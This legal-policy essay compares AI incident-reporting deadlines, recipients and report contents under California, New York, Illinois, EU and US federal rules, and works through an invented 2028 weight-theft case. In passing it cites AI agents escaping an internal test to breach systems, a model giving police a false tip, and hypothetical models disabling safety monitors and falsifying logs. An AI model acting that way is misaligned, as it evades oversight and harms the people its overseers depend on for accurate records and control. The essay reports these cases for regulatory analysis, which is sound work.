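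A faster method is for a developer to search its own logs for commands, file names or addresses that a victim has published. If a distinctive command appears in both the developer's and the victim's logs at the same second, that is close to conclusive evidence that the developer's model was involved. Only the developer can run this search, and SB 53 does not require it. Signatories of the Code must at least follow news of incidents, so they have less excuse for not checking their logs after a victim describes an attack by an unidentified agent.

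GovAI has recommended that lawmakers require more reliable attribution, and some technical work has begun. CDO Magazine's *NCCoE Targets Agentic AI Risks in 2026 Cybersecurity Roadmap* (2026) reported that a NIST centre planned to study how organisations identify and authenticate software agents and decide what each may do. A dependable identity for each agent would make it much easier to trace ordinary mistakes, such as a form sent to the wrong website. It would help less with an agent that breaks in using somebody else's credentials, because the victim's records would show the wrong identity. In that case, investigators would still have to match the victim's logs against the developer's.

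## When the report is due

The deadline for reporting an event that a developer has traced to its own model ranges from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law. These periods also start at different moments, which can change the due date more than the difference in their lengths does.

| Rule | Time allowed | The period starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the critical safety incident |
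| New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Illinois | 72 hours | learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| All three states, in an emergency | 24 hours | discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
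| EU AI Act, for companies outside the Code | "without undue delay" | (the Act names no starting point) |

### Discovery, determination and reasonable belief

SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee loosely described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself, but a developer may discover an incident long after it happens. Anthropic, for example, took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a reportable incident went unnoticed that long, the developer would still have 15 days from discovering it.

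SB 53 does not define discovery. The safer reading for a developer to follow is that it discovers a critical safety incident when it knows the facts, even if nobody has yet compared them with the statute. The act's instruction to construe it liberally supports this reading. A developer might argue that discovery happens only when its lawyers conclude that the event fits one of the four categories, but that would let it extend its own deadline by delaying the legal analysis.

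Under the text on the New York State Senate website, the 72-hour reporting period can start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The Department of Financial Services, which will house New York's new AI office, already uses the first starting point. It gives the firms it regulates 72 hours to report a cyberattack, counted from when the firm determines that one occurred. According to Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agencies, this could be the moment when technical staff confirm a hack. A firm can therefore delay the start of the 72 hours somewhat by investigating a little longer before confirming anything.

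The second starting point removes most of that control because it depends on what facts the developer has learned, even if nobody at the company has formed the belief. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. If an engineer reads the decisive log on a Monday and the legal team sees it the following week, the 72 hours may have run out before any lawyer knew of the event.

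The natural reading of New York's text is that the 72 hours start at whichever of the two events comes first. A developer could argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later one, but a court would probably reject this, since the reasonable-belief wording would then have no effect on a company that delayed its determination.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the final text of SB 315, has only the reasonable-belief starting point. This differs little from New York's law in practice, because a company that has properly determined that an incident occurred must already have had the facts to support a reasonable belief. New York's determination rule mainly helps prove when the reporting period started. If a regulator finds a dated memo concluding that an incident occurred, the company can't claim a later start.

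According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul's proposal copied California's 15-day deadline and required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. New York's legislative leaders bargained for both the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief rule. Law firms have mostly focused on the shorter deadline. Davis Polk (2026) called it one of the act's most notable departures from California's law and described the reporting criteria as otherwise the same. But the reasonable-belief rule also matters, because it means a company cannot wait until it is certain an incident occurred.

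The rule is hardest to apply to the deception category, where a developer must judge whether a model's deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". A careful risk assessment could take three weeks, but if the logs already supported a reasonable belief on the first day, the report was due on the fourth. The developer can reply that the assessment supplied the missing facts. Sometimes it will be right, for instance when the assessment included new tests of the model, but the reply is much weaker if the developer only reread the same logs.

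The 72 hours can start late when a catastrophe is defined by dollars of damage. If the estimated damage from a model's cyberattack passes $1 billion only in the sixth week, the 72 hours start that week under the strict reading of the definition. By then the attack would have been in the news for more than a month.

### The 24-hour notice

All three states also require an emergency notice. A developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident threatens someone with imminent death or serious injury. The 24 hours appear to start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be after it discovers the incident. If a developer learned on Wednesday that criminals had hurt someone with a stolen model, and on Friday that they were about to attack again, the emergency notice would be due on Saturday.

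The emergency rule has a serious gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require that somebody has already suffered harm. In those categories, it can only lead to warnings of further harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and announce that they will use them against a hospital the next day, the threat is imminent, but no critical safety incident has happened yet, so the state acts do not require the developer to warn anyone.

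The deception category is the exception. If a model controlling equipment in a chemical laboratory disables a safety monitor and falsifies its records to hide this, and staff could be hurt at any moment, the developer would have to give notice within 24 hours, provided the deception also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

California and New York make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" the emergency rule, so a developer could argue that an emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. Illinois omits those words, and the argument is weak even in California and New York, because the notice may go to a police force that has no role under the act. A cautious developer would send both the notice and the report.

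### The four periods in the Code of Practice

Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, the time allowed for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

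The deadlines are not ordered by severity, since developers have ten days to report a death but five to report a theft of weights. The periods of two, ten and 15 days match those that Article 73 of the AI Act sets for providers of high-risk systems, and the Code adds the five-day period for breaches. The Code does not explain the order, but a plausible reason is that a failing power grid or an intruder in a network may still be spreading damage, so officials can act on an early report. It can take longer to establish whether a model played any part in a death.

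Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident". But a signatory must report only if the model led to the harm or if it suspects so with reasonable likelihood, and that suspicion can come later. For example, a developer might learn on 1 June that a man who died had been talking to its chatbot, but not suspect a connection until 20 June, when its staff read the conversations. Read literally, the ten days ended on 11 June, before the duty to report existed. The sensible reading is that the period runs from 20 June to 30 June. The AI Office could still ask why nobody read the conversations for 19 days.

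The Code allows exceptions to the reporting periods in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. An attack that occupied the whole security team might qualify. But the two-day and five-day periods are meant for major attacks, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the exception.

After the first report, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the signatory may cover them all in the report on the first, but it must meet the first incident's deadline.

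The Code's glossary treats an incident as resolved when the signatory has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" matter for stolen weights, because the developer cannot get the thieves' copy back. Without that qualification, a theft could stay unresolved and the developer would have to send an update every four weeks indefinitely.

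A company that has not signed the Code is held only to the Act's deadline of "without undue delay". It could argue that a complicated breach justified eight days instead of five. The AI Office would probably still compare its timing with the Code's periods, so the company would need to explain what it did in the extra three days.

### A theft in March 2028

The following invented case shows how the rules work together. It assumes that the December 2026 texts still apply and that the developer is covered in all three states, has signed the Code, and sells the model in the EU.

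On Monday 6 March 2028 at 09:00, the developer finds that somebody has copied its model weights. On Wednesday 8 March at 15:00, it learns that the thieves used the copy in a cyberattack on a hospital, and that the attack injured a patient. The table lists the reports in the order they fall due.

| Report | Start | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency notice in all three states, if the thieves still pose an imminent danger | Wednesday 8 March, 15:00 | Thursday 9 March, 15:00 |
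| New York and Illinois | Wednesday 8 March, 15:00 | Saturday 11 March, 15:00 |
| EU Code, for the theft of the weights | Monday 6 March | Saturday 11 March |
| EU Code, for the cyberattack on the hospital | Wednesday 8 March | Monday 13 March |
| EU Code, for the patient's injury, if it is serious | Wednesday 8 March | Thursday 23 March |
| California | Wednesday 8 March | Thursday 23 March |

The state periods start only on Wednesday because the theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. On Monday the developer knew only of the theft. The reasonable-belief rule does not change this, since it requires reason to believe that an incident "has occurred", and no injury had occurred by Monday, even if the theft made one likely.

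The due dates would also be the same if the attack had taken place on Tuesday, because the developer had no reason until Wednesday to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. If the news from the hospital had not arrived until 8 September, the New York and Illinois reports would have been due on 11 September, six months after the theft. If no one had been injured, no state report would have been due.

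The New York and Illinois deadlines could come earlier if the developer had good evidence before it had proof. Suppose the hospital announces on Tuesday at 11:00 that an attack has injured a patient, and publishes the attackers' commands. The developer's engineers, who already know that their model has been stolen, recognise its style in the commands. These facts probably support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the reports would be due on Friday 10 March at 11:00, even though confirmation came only on Wednesday. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on Wednesday and keep the later deadline.

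More facts can also shorten the EU timetable. If the attack permanently destroyed patient records that the hospital needs to operate, it might count as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer would then have two days from Wednesday, so its report would be due on Friday 10 March, a day before the report on the theft. If the patient died of the injury, the ten-day period would also apply, but no report would be due earlier because the five-day period for the cyberattack ends sooner.

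Most developers in this position would file one EU report by 11 March and include everything they knew by then. If they filed on that day, the first update would be due by 8 April. If they resolved the incident on 20 April, the final report would be due by 19 June.

Two of the reports fall due on a Saturday. Neither the reporting sections of the state acts nor the Code's rules on timing mention weekends. General rules on computing time sometimes move a deadline to the next working day, but it is doubtful whether they apply to a period that a statute sets in hours. A developer should plan to file on the Saturday and have someone with authority to approve the report available that weekend.

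### What the extra time buys

According to the reporting page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the California law is meant to provide the government and the public with "timely and accurate information". Setting a deadline requires a trade-off between timeliness and accuracy.

A short reporting period gives officials a chance to act while the danger continues. In the March 2028 case, a report on 11 March would let New York warn other hospitals, or pass the information to federal investigators while the thieves' rented servers were still running. A report on 23 March might come too late for either. New York's lawmakers gave this reason in the act's findings, calling timely reporting essential for informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

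A longer period lets the developer check its facts before reporting. This should mean fewer false alarms, which matters to a small office that has to review every report. It also makes the report less likely to delay containment. Often only a few engineers understand the affected system well enough to stop an incident, and the same engineers have to explain it to the lawyers.

The state reports take little work because they need only a few short entries. The legal analysis takes more time, though New York's and Illinois's rules reduce it slightly because the test is only whether a belief would be reasonable. A developer also has some protection if an early report turns out to be wrong, because the acts' ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

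In the Hugging Face breach, a 15-day deadline would probably not have produced a much more accurate report than a shorter one. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July 2026 that its own agents were responsible. If the breach was reportable and the deadlines ran from that day, a 72-hour report would have been due on 23 July, a report under the Code on 25 July and a California report on 4 August. OpenAI's full investigation and METR and Redwood's analysis, which corrected the first explanation of the agents' motives, came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI found the evidence. A report on any of the three due dates would probably have repeated that mistaken explanation.

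This is only one case, and an unusually complicated one. In a simpler incident, such as a forklift agent ignoring a stop command, a developer might well understand the cause within 15 days. But for the incidents that most concern legislators, a report filed at California's 15-day deadline would come too late to serve as a warning and before the developer could give a reliable account of what happened.

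From 1 January 2027, California's longer period will also save little work for most developers. A company that has to report to New York or Illinois within 72 hours will already have written the report, and could send Cal OES a copy the same day. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to set up procedures for timely reporting, and it would make sense for a company operating nationally to build them around the shortest deadline. Even so, in the 2028 case, Cal OES might receive its report 12 days after the offices in New York and Illinois did.

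### A short notice, then a full report

Since 2018, EU data protection law has combined a short reporting deadline with time to investigate. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that controls personal data must, where feasible, notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A late notification must include the reasons for the delay. If the company does not have all the information in time, it may provide the rest in phases.

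The period for a data protection notice starts at a similar point to New York's, but a data breach can be reportable even if no one is injured. If the thieves in the March 2028 case had also copied European users' records, and the developer had known this on Monday morning, the notice would have been due on the morning of Thursday 9 March. That is two days before the New York and Illinois reports were due and two weeks before California's.

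The Code of Practice also has developers report in stages. Signatories can leave the root cause analysis out of the first report and add it later, and if they lack other information, they can note what is missing. The warning therefore arrives within days and the explanation within months. The Code also sets deadlines for the updates, whereas the data protection rule only forbids undue further delay.

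The three American acts require a single report. A developer that learns more after filing "may" file an amended report but does not have to. If a company reports a theft to New York after 72 hours without yet knowing how the thieves got in, and finds out a month later, the act does not require it to tell the state. This weakness is worse in New York and Illinois than in California, because their shorter deadlines leave developers more to discover after filing.

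In their July 2026 commentary on the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena thought that only a small subset of the most severe incidents needed a rapid response from law enforcement, and that many others, including this breach, could have more relaxed deadlines. Where fast reporting would interfere with containment, they proposed that the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report once the developer had resolved the event or officials asked for it.

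A bare notice may not give officials enough to act on, depending on the incident. "Somebody stole our weights on Monday" is enough to alert investigators and other developers, but "our model deceived us" is of little use without details. Staff also have to write two documents instead of one. The second is the larger burden, although a serious company would investigate a major incident and record its findings anyway.

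The deadline for the second report is harder to set. If it depends on when the incident is resolved, the developer partly controls it, because the developer decides when its corrective measures are complete. The Code's four-weekly updates limit the incentive to delay, because the developer must keep filing them until the incident is resolved. A law that required both reports but not the updates would need a fixed final deadline, such as 90 days after the first report.

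New York may be able to add a second reporting stage without new legislation. The new office's rulemaking power, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, expressly covers "post-critical safety incident information". The office could use it to require a follow-up report 60 days after the first.

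## Where the report goes and what it must say

Reports go to different offices under each law, so a developer may have to file several for one incident. In the March 2028 case, in which thieves copy a developer's model weights and use them to attack a hospital, the developer would have to report to five offices: Cal OES in California, DIGIT in New York, both IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General in Illinois, and the European Commission's AI Office. If the thieves were still a danger, the developer would also have to warn an authority that could act against them.

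### The state offices

California is the only state already accepting incident reports. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that shares information about cyber threats, runs a secure web portal for these reports, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives the link and a QR code. Large developers use the same portal to submit their periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

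New York's DIGIT opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026, but so far only for large frontier developers to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the portal is behind a login. Using the same login for incident reports would be a problem, because smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the act as covering companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which is right for registration but wrong for incident reports. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a mechanism that any frontier developer or member of the public can use, so by 1 January 2027 DIGIT will need a way for people to report incidents without an account.

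DIGIT's first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, became deputy director only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT will receive the reports, while a new unit under the state's Attorney General will enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

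Illinois is the only state where the developer must report directly to the official who can sue it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the report goes to both IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General, although the act requires only IEMA-OHS to set up a reporting mechanism. Unless that mechanism also sends a copy to the Attorney General, the developer will have to send one itself. In California and New York, the Attorney General may see a report only if the receiving office passes it on. Lawyers may therefore draft the Illinois report more cautiously, and since most companies will want their reports to match, California and New York may get more cautious reports too.

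Members of the public can use all three state channels. This matters most to victims, who often notice an attack before the developer does. In the 2028 case, the hospital could report the attack to New York itself, but it would struggle to complete the report. New York requires the same information from the public as from developers, including why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A hospital would seldom know either. California and New York must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

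Employees can report separately. In Illinois, staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can call the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. Spangler reported that New York's Attorney General has publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development.

### The AI Office and national authorities

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, but it does not explain when reporting to national authorities is appropriate. The sensible test is whether a national authority may need to act. If thieves copy a model's weights from a server in California, the AI Office is the natural recipient, because it supervises the model's provider. If they then use the stolen model to attack a hospital in Lyon, French authorities may need to protect other hospitals,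 so the provider should tell them as well.

A provider cannot assume that the AI Office will forward its report to the national authority in time, and that authority may know nothing about the model involved. Sending the same document to both takes little extra work.

### Choosing an authority in an emergency

The 24-hour emergency notice has no fixed recipient. The California and New York acts require the developer to notify an authority suited to "the nature of that incident", and to do so "as required by law". The authority can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

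The kind of help needed depends on the incident. If a model has disabled the safety system in a chemical laboratory, the fire service can evacuate the building, which an office that handles cyberattacks cannot do. If someone is using a model to release a pathogen, the developer should call the FBI and the local health department. The choice of agency then depends on jurisdiction. Suppose the hospital in the 2028 case is in Buffalo, New York. The Buffalo police could go to the hospital, but they could do little about attackers who rent servers in another country. The FBI would be the better choice because it investigates attacks that cross state and national borders, though a cautious developer would call both. Cal OES is a public safety agency, but it has no authority in Buffalo.

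The phrase "as required by law" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the developer must also follow any other law that specifies whom to notify, or that the developer must give notice only where another law already requires it. A court would probably prefer the first meaning, because under the second, the emergency rule would add almost nothing.

Neither state lists what an emergency notice must contain, so a phone call is enough. The developer should still record whom it called and when, in case it has to prove it met the 24-hour limit.

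The way a notice is sent also matters. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. That breach did not threaten anyone's life, but in an emergency that did, an email left unread over a weekend would arguably not count as disclosure to an appropriate authority.

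The reporting sections in California and New York do not require a developer to notify the victim. In the 2028 case, the developer could meet every state deadline without contacting the hospital.

### The state report

A state report has four required items:

1. the date of the critical safety incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as one;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

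According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois text requires the agency's reporting mechanism to include all four items but lists only the first three in the developer's own duty. A developer should answer all four, since the form will include them.

The table below completes the state report for the 2028 case, with some invented facts added. The developer's logs show that the thieves copied the weights on Saturday 4 March, two days before anyone noticed. The attack injured the patient on Tuesday 7 March, and the hospital's investigators found the stolen weights on a server the attackers had rented. The developer files on Saturday 11 March.

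| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 7 March 2028, when the attack injured a patient. Intruders copied the weights on 4 March. The company discovered the copying on 6 March and learned of the injury on 8 March. |
| Why it qualifies | Unauthorized exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that resulted in bodily injury. The hospital's investigators found the stolen weights on the attackers' server. |
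| Statement | Intruders copied the weights of one of the company's models from a storage server. They used the copy to attack a hospital in Buffalo. The attack stopped a drug pump and injured one patient. |
| Internal use | No. The intruders took the weights from storage and ran the copy outside the company. |

The acts require the date of the incident. The best single answer is 7 March, because the theft was not a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. A report with only that date would leave out the two days before the company noticed the theft, so it is more honest to give all four dates.

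Whether the incident was "associated with" internal use is also open to argument, because the acts do not define the phrase. If the intruders had taken an unreleased model from the computers where staff were using it, the company would have better reason to answer yes. For the Hugging Face breach, the answer would plainly have been yes, because the agents escaped from an internal test.

The second item may be the most uncomfortable to write, because explaining why an event qualifies means arguing that the developer's own model or security was involved in an injury, a catastrophe or a deception. The form has no obvious place for a company to say that an event probably does not qualify and that it is reporting only to be safe. Its best option is to name the closest category and describe its doubts. The Code of Practice assures developers that a report admits no wrongdoing, but the reporting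 sections in California and New York contain no equivalent assurance.

The four items leave out much that officials would need. A developer can answer all of them without naming the model, listing what it has done in response, or saying which other organisations are at risk. In the 2028 case, New York officials would most want to know what flaw the attackers used, so that they could warn other hospitals with the same equipment. The short statement could include that, but the act does not require it.

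The state offices could ask for more. Counsel Stack's text of SB 53 lists what the reporting mechanism must include and sets no maximum, so Cal OES could add questions to its form, but it is doubtful whether a developer would break the law by leaving them blank. New York's DIGIT has more power to get answers, because the rulemaking section on Public.Law would let it require a developer to name the model and its corrective measures.

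A developer with 72 hours to file often knows little more than the four items, so it might answer extra questions by guessing.

### The report under the Code of Practice

The Code requires much more. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists the incident's timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The signatory must also include any pattern of near misses connected to the incident. Here is an invented initial report for the same theft, also filed on 11 March.

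| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Copying on 4 March; discovery on 6 March; attack and injury on 7 March; company learns of the injury on 8 March. The thieves still hold the copy. |
| Harm | Theft of model weights. One patient injured. The hospital's pharmacy system was out of use for two days. |
| Affected parties | The patient, the hospital and the company. Other hospitals with the same remote-access software may be at risk. |
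| Chain of events | Intruders entered the company's storage network and copied the weights. They loaded the copy onto a rented server and directed it to find a way into the hospital's network. It found a flaw in the remote-access software. |
| Model's involvement | Files on the rented server show that the model wrote the code that exploited the flaw. The company has no logs of this, because the copy ran outside its systems. |
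| Corrective actions | The company has closed the storage server, replaced staff credentials and given the attackers' server address to the FBI. |
| Root cause | Not yet known. The company will report its findings in the update due by 8 April. |
| Earlier near misses | In January, an intruder tried to reach the same storage server and failed. |

The developer can fill in only about half of this from its own records. It can establish how the thieves got in, but it depends on the hospital's investigators to learn what the model did afterwards. If the hospital's lawyers refuse to share the files, that part of the report may lack detail.

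A complete root cause analysis would have to explain how intruders reached the weights and why the model helped to attack a hospital, which a well-trained model should refuse to do. The thieves may have removed its safeguards with further training, or the safeguards may never have worked. The second possibility would matter far more to the AI Office, because customers would be using the same weak safeguards.

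The near-miss entry also shows why a longer form is useful. The failed attempt in January was not reportable at the time and would not appear in a state report at all. Together with the March theft, it suggests that the company had two months' warning.

Requiring more detail does not guarantee a full account. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, as Fischer and Presta recounted. But the longer form gives officials a standard for calling a report incomplete. A state official who received vague but accurate answers to all four items would have little ground to complain.

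### The federal channel

The US federal government has also asked for incident reports, and in October 2026 it began describing them as compulsory. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force that President Trump had recently formed, issued a statement after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications. It said developers had to disclose and remedy such incidents as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises the statement from an Axios report, which found that it named no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

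"Mandates" is therefore too strong a word. A task force statement cannot create a legal duty for private companies. That takes an act of Congress or an agency regulation made under one. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September does not fill the gap, because it is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump has called it "morally binding".

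The Force did not propose to change this at its first official meeting on 15 October, where it discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

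The most concrete federal request came a day later, in the voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published for companies that train and test AI agents. The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The state acts omit the first of these, and a developer that followed it would have called the hospital. According to Hoefer, the guidance also creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A company can therefore tell the federal government about an event that no state law or EU rule requires it to report.

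The guidance covers control incidents, such as agents making unauthorized payments, contacting outsiders or moving physical equipment. The Force's planned system also covers attacks by people on a company's models. In the 2028 case, human thieves stole the weights and directed the copy, so the theft would fall under the Force's system but would not be a control incident.

In November, the Force appears to have moved further from compulsory reporting. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reported that the Force had advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, to encourage them to report critical incidents voluntarily. Emergent is a software company that publishes news, and its account relies on an unnamed official, so its details warrant caution. Emergent also reported that Michael was still working with companies on standard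 reporting protocols.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to CISA once the agency issues its final rule, but the draft rule was not written for AI safety incidents. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. CISA has meanwhile added more detail on attackers' techniques to its existing form. As is usual in cyber reporting, the rule requires the victim to report, so in the 2028 case it would suit the hospital better than the developer. NIST, NSA and CISA drew the same distinction, describing an AI system as the source of a control incident and a computer system or its data as the target of a cybersecurity incident.

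As of December 2026, a developer that did not report an incident to the federal government would not violate any AI-specific federal reporting law, but it would risk angering an administration that buys AI services and has warned companies that it will not tolerate delay.

### Replacing a state report with a federal one

All three state acts let a federal standard replace their own reporting rules. Under SB 53, Cal OES can adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

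A developer that wants to use the federal standard then declares its intent to Cal OES. After that, it complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates California law. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke the designation once the document no longer meets the conditions.

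Cal OES can designate guidance as well as law, so a voluntary federal document could become enforceable in California against any company that chose to rely on it.

New York copied the rule but added that a developer following a designated federal standard must send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so after a designation there, Cal OES might never see the reports. It would then have less to review and less to include in its annual summary. The Legislature could fix this by adopting New York's requirement.

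Illinois requires more of a federal regime. Morrison Foerster explains that IEMA-OHS, after consulting the Attorney General, must list on its website any federal regime that has equivalent or stricter requirements for incident reporting, catastrophic risk mitigation and independent audits. A federal rule covering only incident reports would not qualify.

None of these provisions appears to have replaced a state report so far. New York's and Illinois's acts take effect only on 1 January 2027. In California, Cal OES's reporting page mentions no designated federal standard, and there has been little to designate. The October guidance is the nearest candidate, but it would probably fail the equivalence test because its definition of a control incident differs from the state's. It includes uninstructed actions that harm nobody, which California's definition mostly excludes. It omits the theft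 of model weights by an intruder and the use of a model to build a chemical weapon, both of which can lead to critical safety incidents. The rule CISA is preparing would also fit poorly, since its purpose is to track attacks on infrastructure rather than the risks of frontier models.

The best candidate may be whatever reporting system Michael builds. If it covered breaches, hacks and loss of control, had a deadline of 15 days or less, and aimed to reduce catastrophic risk, Cal OES could designate it even if it remained voluntary. Developers would welcome the designation, because one federal report could replace several state ones. It would also partly address the White House's complaint to Spangler that a "patchwork" of state laws holds back innovation. The states would have to decide whether they trusted the federal office to pass on warnings in time.

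## What happens after a report, and when none is filed

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every critical safety incident report from a developer. The reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, sets no deadline for the review and does not require Cal OES to reply, ask questions or warn anyone. It also does not let the office order a developer to change or withdraw a model. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended giving California authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

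Reviewing reports also involves choices. Suppose Cal OES receives two reports on one day, one about a forklift agent that broke a worker's leg and one about a model that falsified its logs to hide that it had switched off a monitor. Only the first involves an injury, but the second may point to a much greater danger, and the four required items give reviewers little basis for comparing them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), counts the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Michael Chen, a co-author, now works at Cal OES.

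Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can respond to a report by demanding documents from the provider, evaluating the model, and asking the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

### Who may read a report

Cal OES and the California Attorney General may each share an incident report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity, but they can still share a sensitive report. In the hypothetical theft of March 2028, either office could send the FBI the details of how the thieves got in and give legislators a shorter version.

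The list of recipients omits other states, foreign governments, victims and rival developers. "State agencies" most naturally means California's own. Cal OES could therefore tell the FBI about the attack on the Buffalo hospital, but the section does not expressly authorize it to tell New York.

Incident reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so Cal OES can refuse a journalist who asks for one. The same exemption covers the summaries of risk from internal use and reports from protected employees. It does not stop a developer from publishing its own report.

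CalMatters (2025) reported that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". KQED compared the law with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches. If an AI agent copied a clinic's patient records, the patients would probably hear about the breach, but no law would require anyone to tell them that an AI model had carried it out.

It makes sense to keep a report confidential at first, because it may describe a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, and a company that expects publication will write less. But secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting the report. METR and Redwood could correct OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack only because the company had shared its agents' transcripts. An exemption that lapsed after a year or two would protect an unfixed flaw and still allow that kind of correction, but none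 of the state acts has one.

New York gives its office, DIGIT, more freedom to share reports than California does. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), DIGIT may send reports to "other governmental entities", taking into account factors such as an incident's severity and any continuing risk. It may also consider trade secrets and security, but does not have to. It must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. It can also share the summaries of risk from internal use, which California's sharing clause does not mention.

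New York's records law does not apply to these reports, even after DIGIT has sent them to another government body. But the exemption probably cannot bind other states, so if DIGIT sent a copy to Ohio, Ohio's records law would determine whether a journalist there could obtain it.

In September, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan was concerned about risks from internal use, where models sometimes run with fewer safeguards. Without shared reports, a state with no frontier AI law of its own would have to learn of an incident from the news or the federal government. The proposal suits New York because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services and section 1422 does not limit which governments DIGIT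 may share with.

Sharing might go only one way, because California would probably need new legislation to contribute its reports. Sending a report to more offices would also make it more likely to leak, which would be dangerous if it described an unfixed flaw. DIGIT might therefore do better to send most states a short warning and give the full report only to those that need to act.

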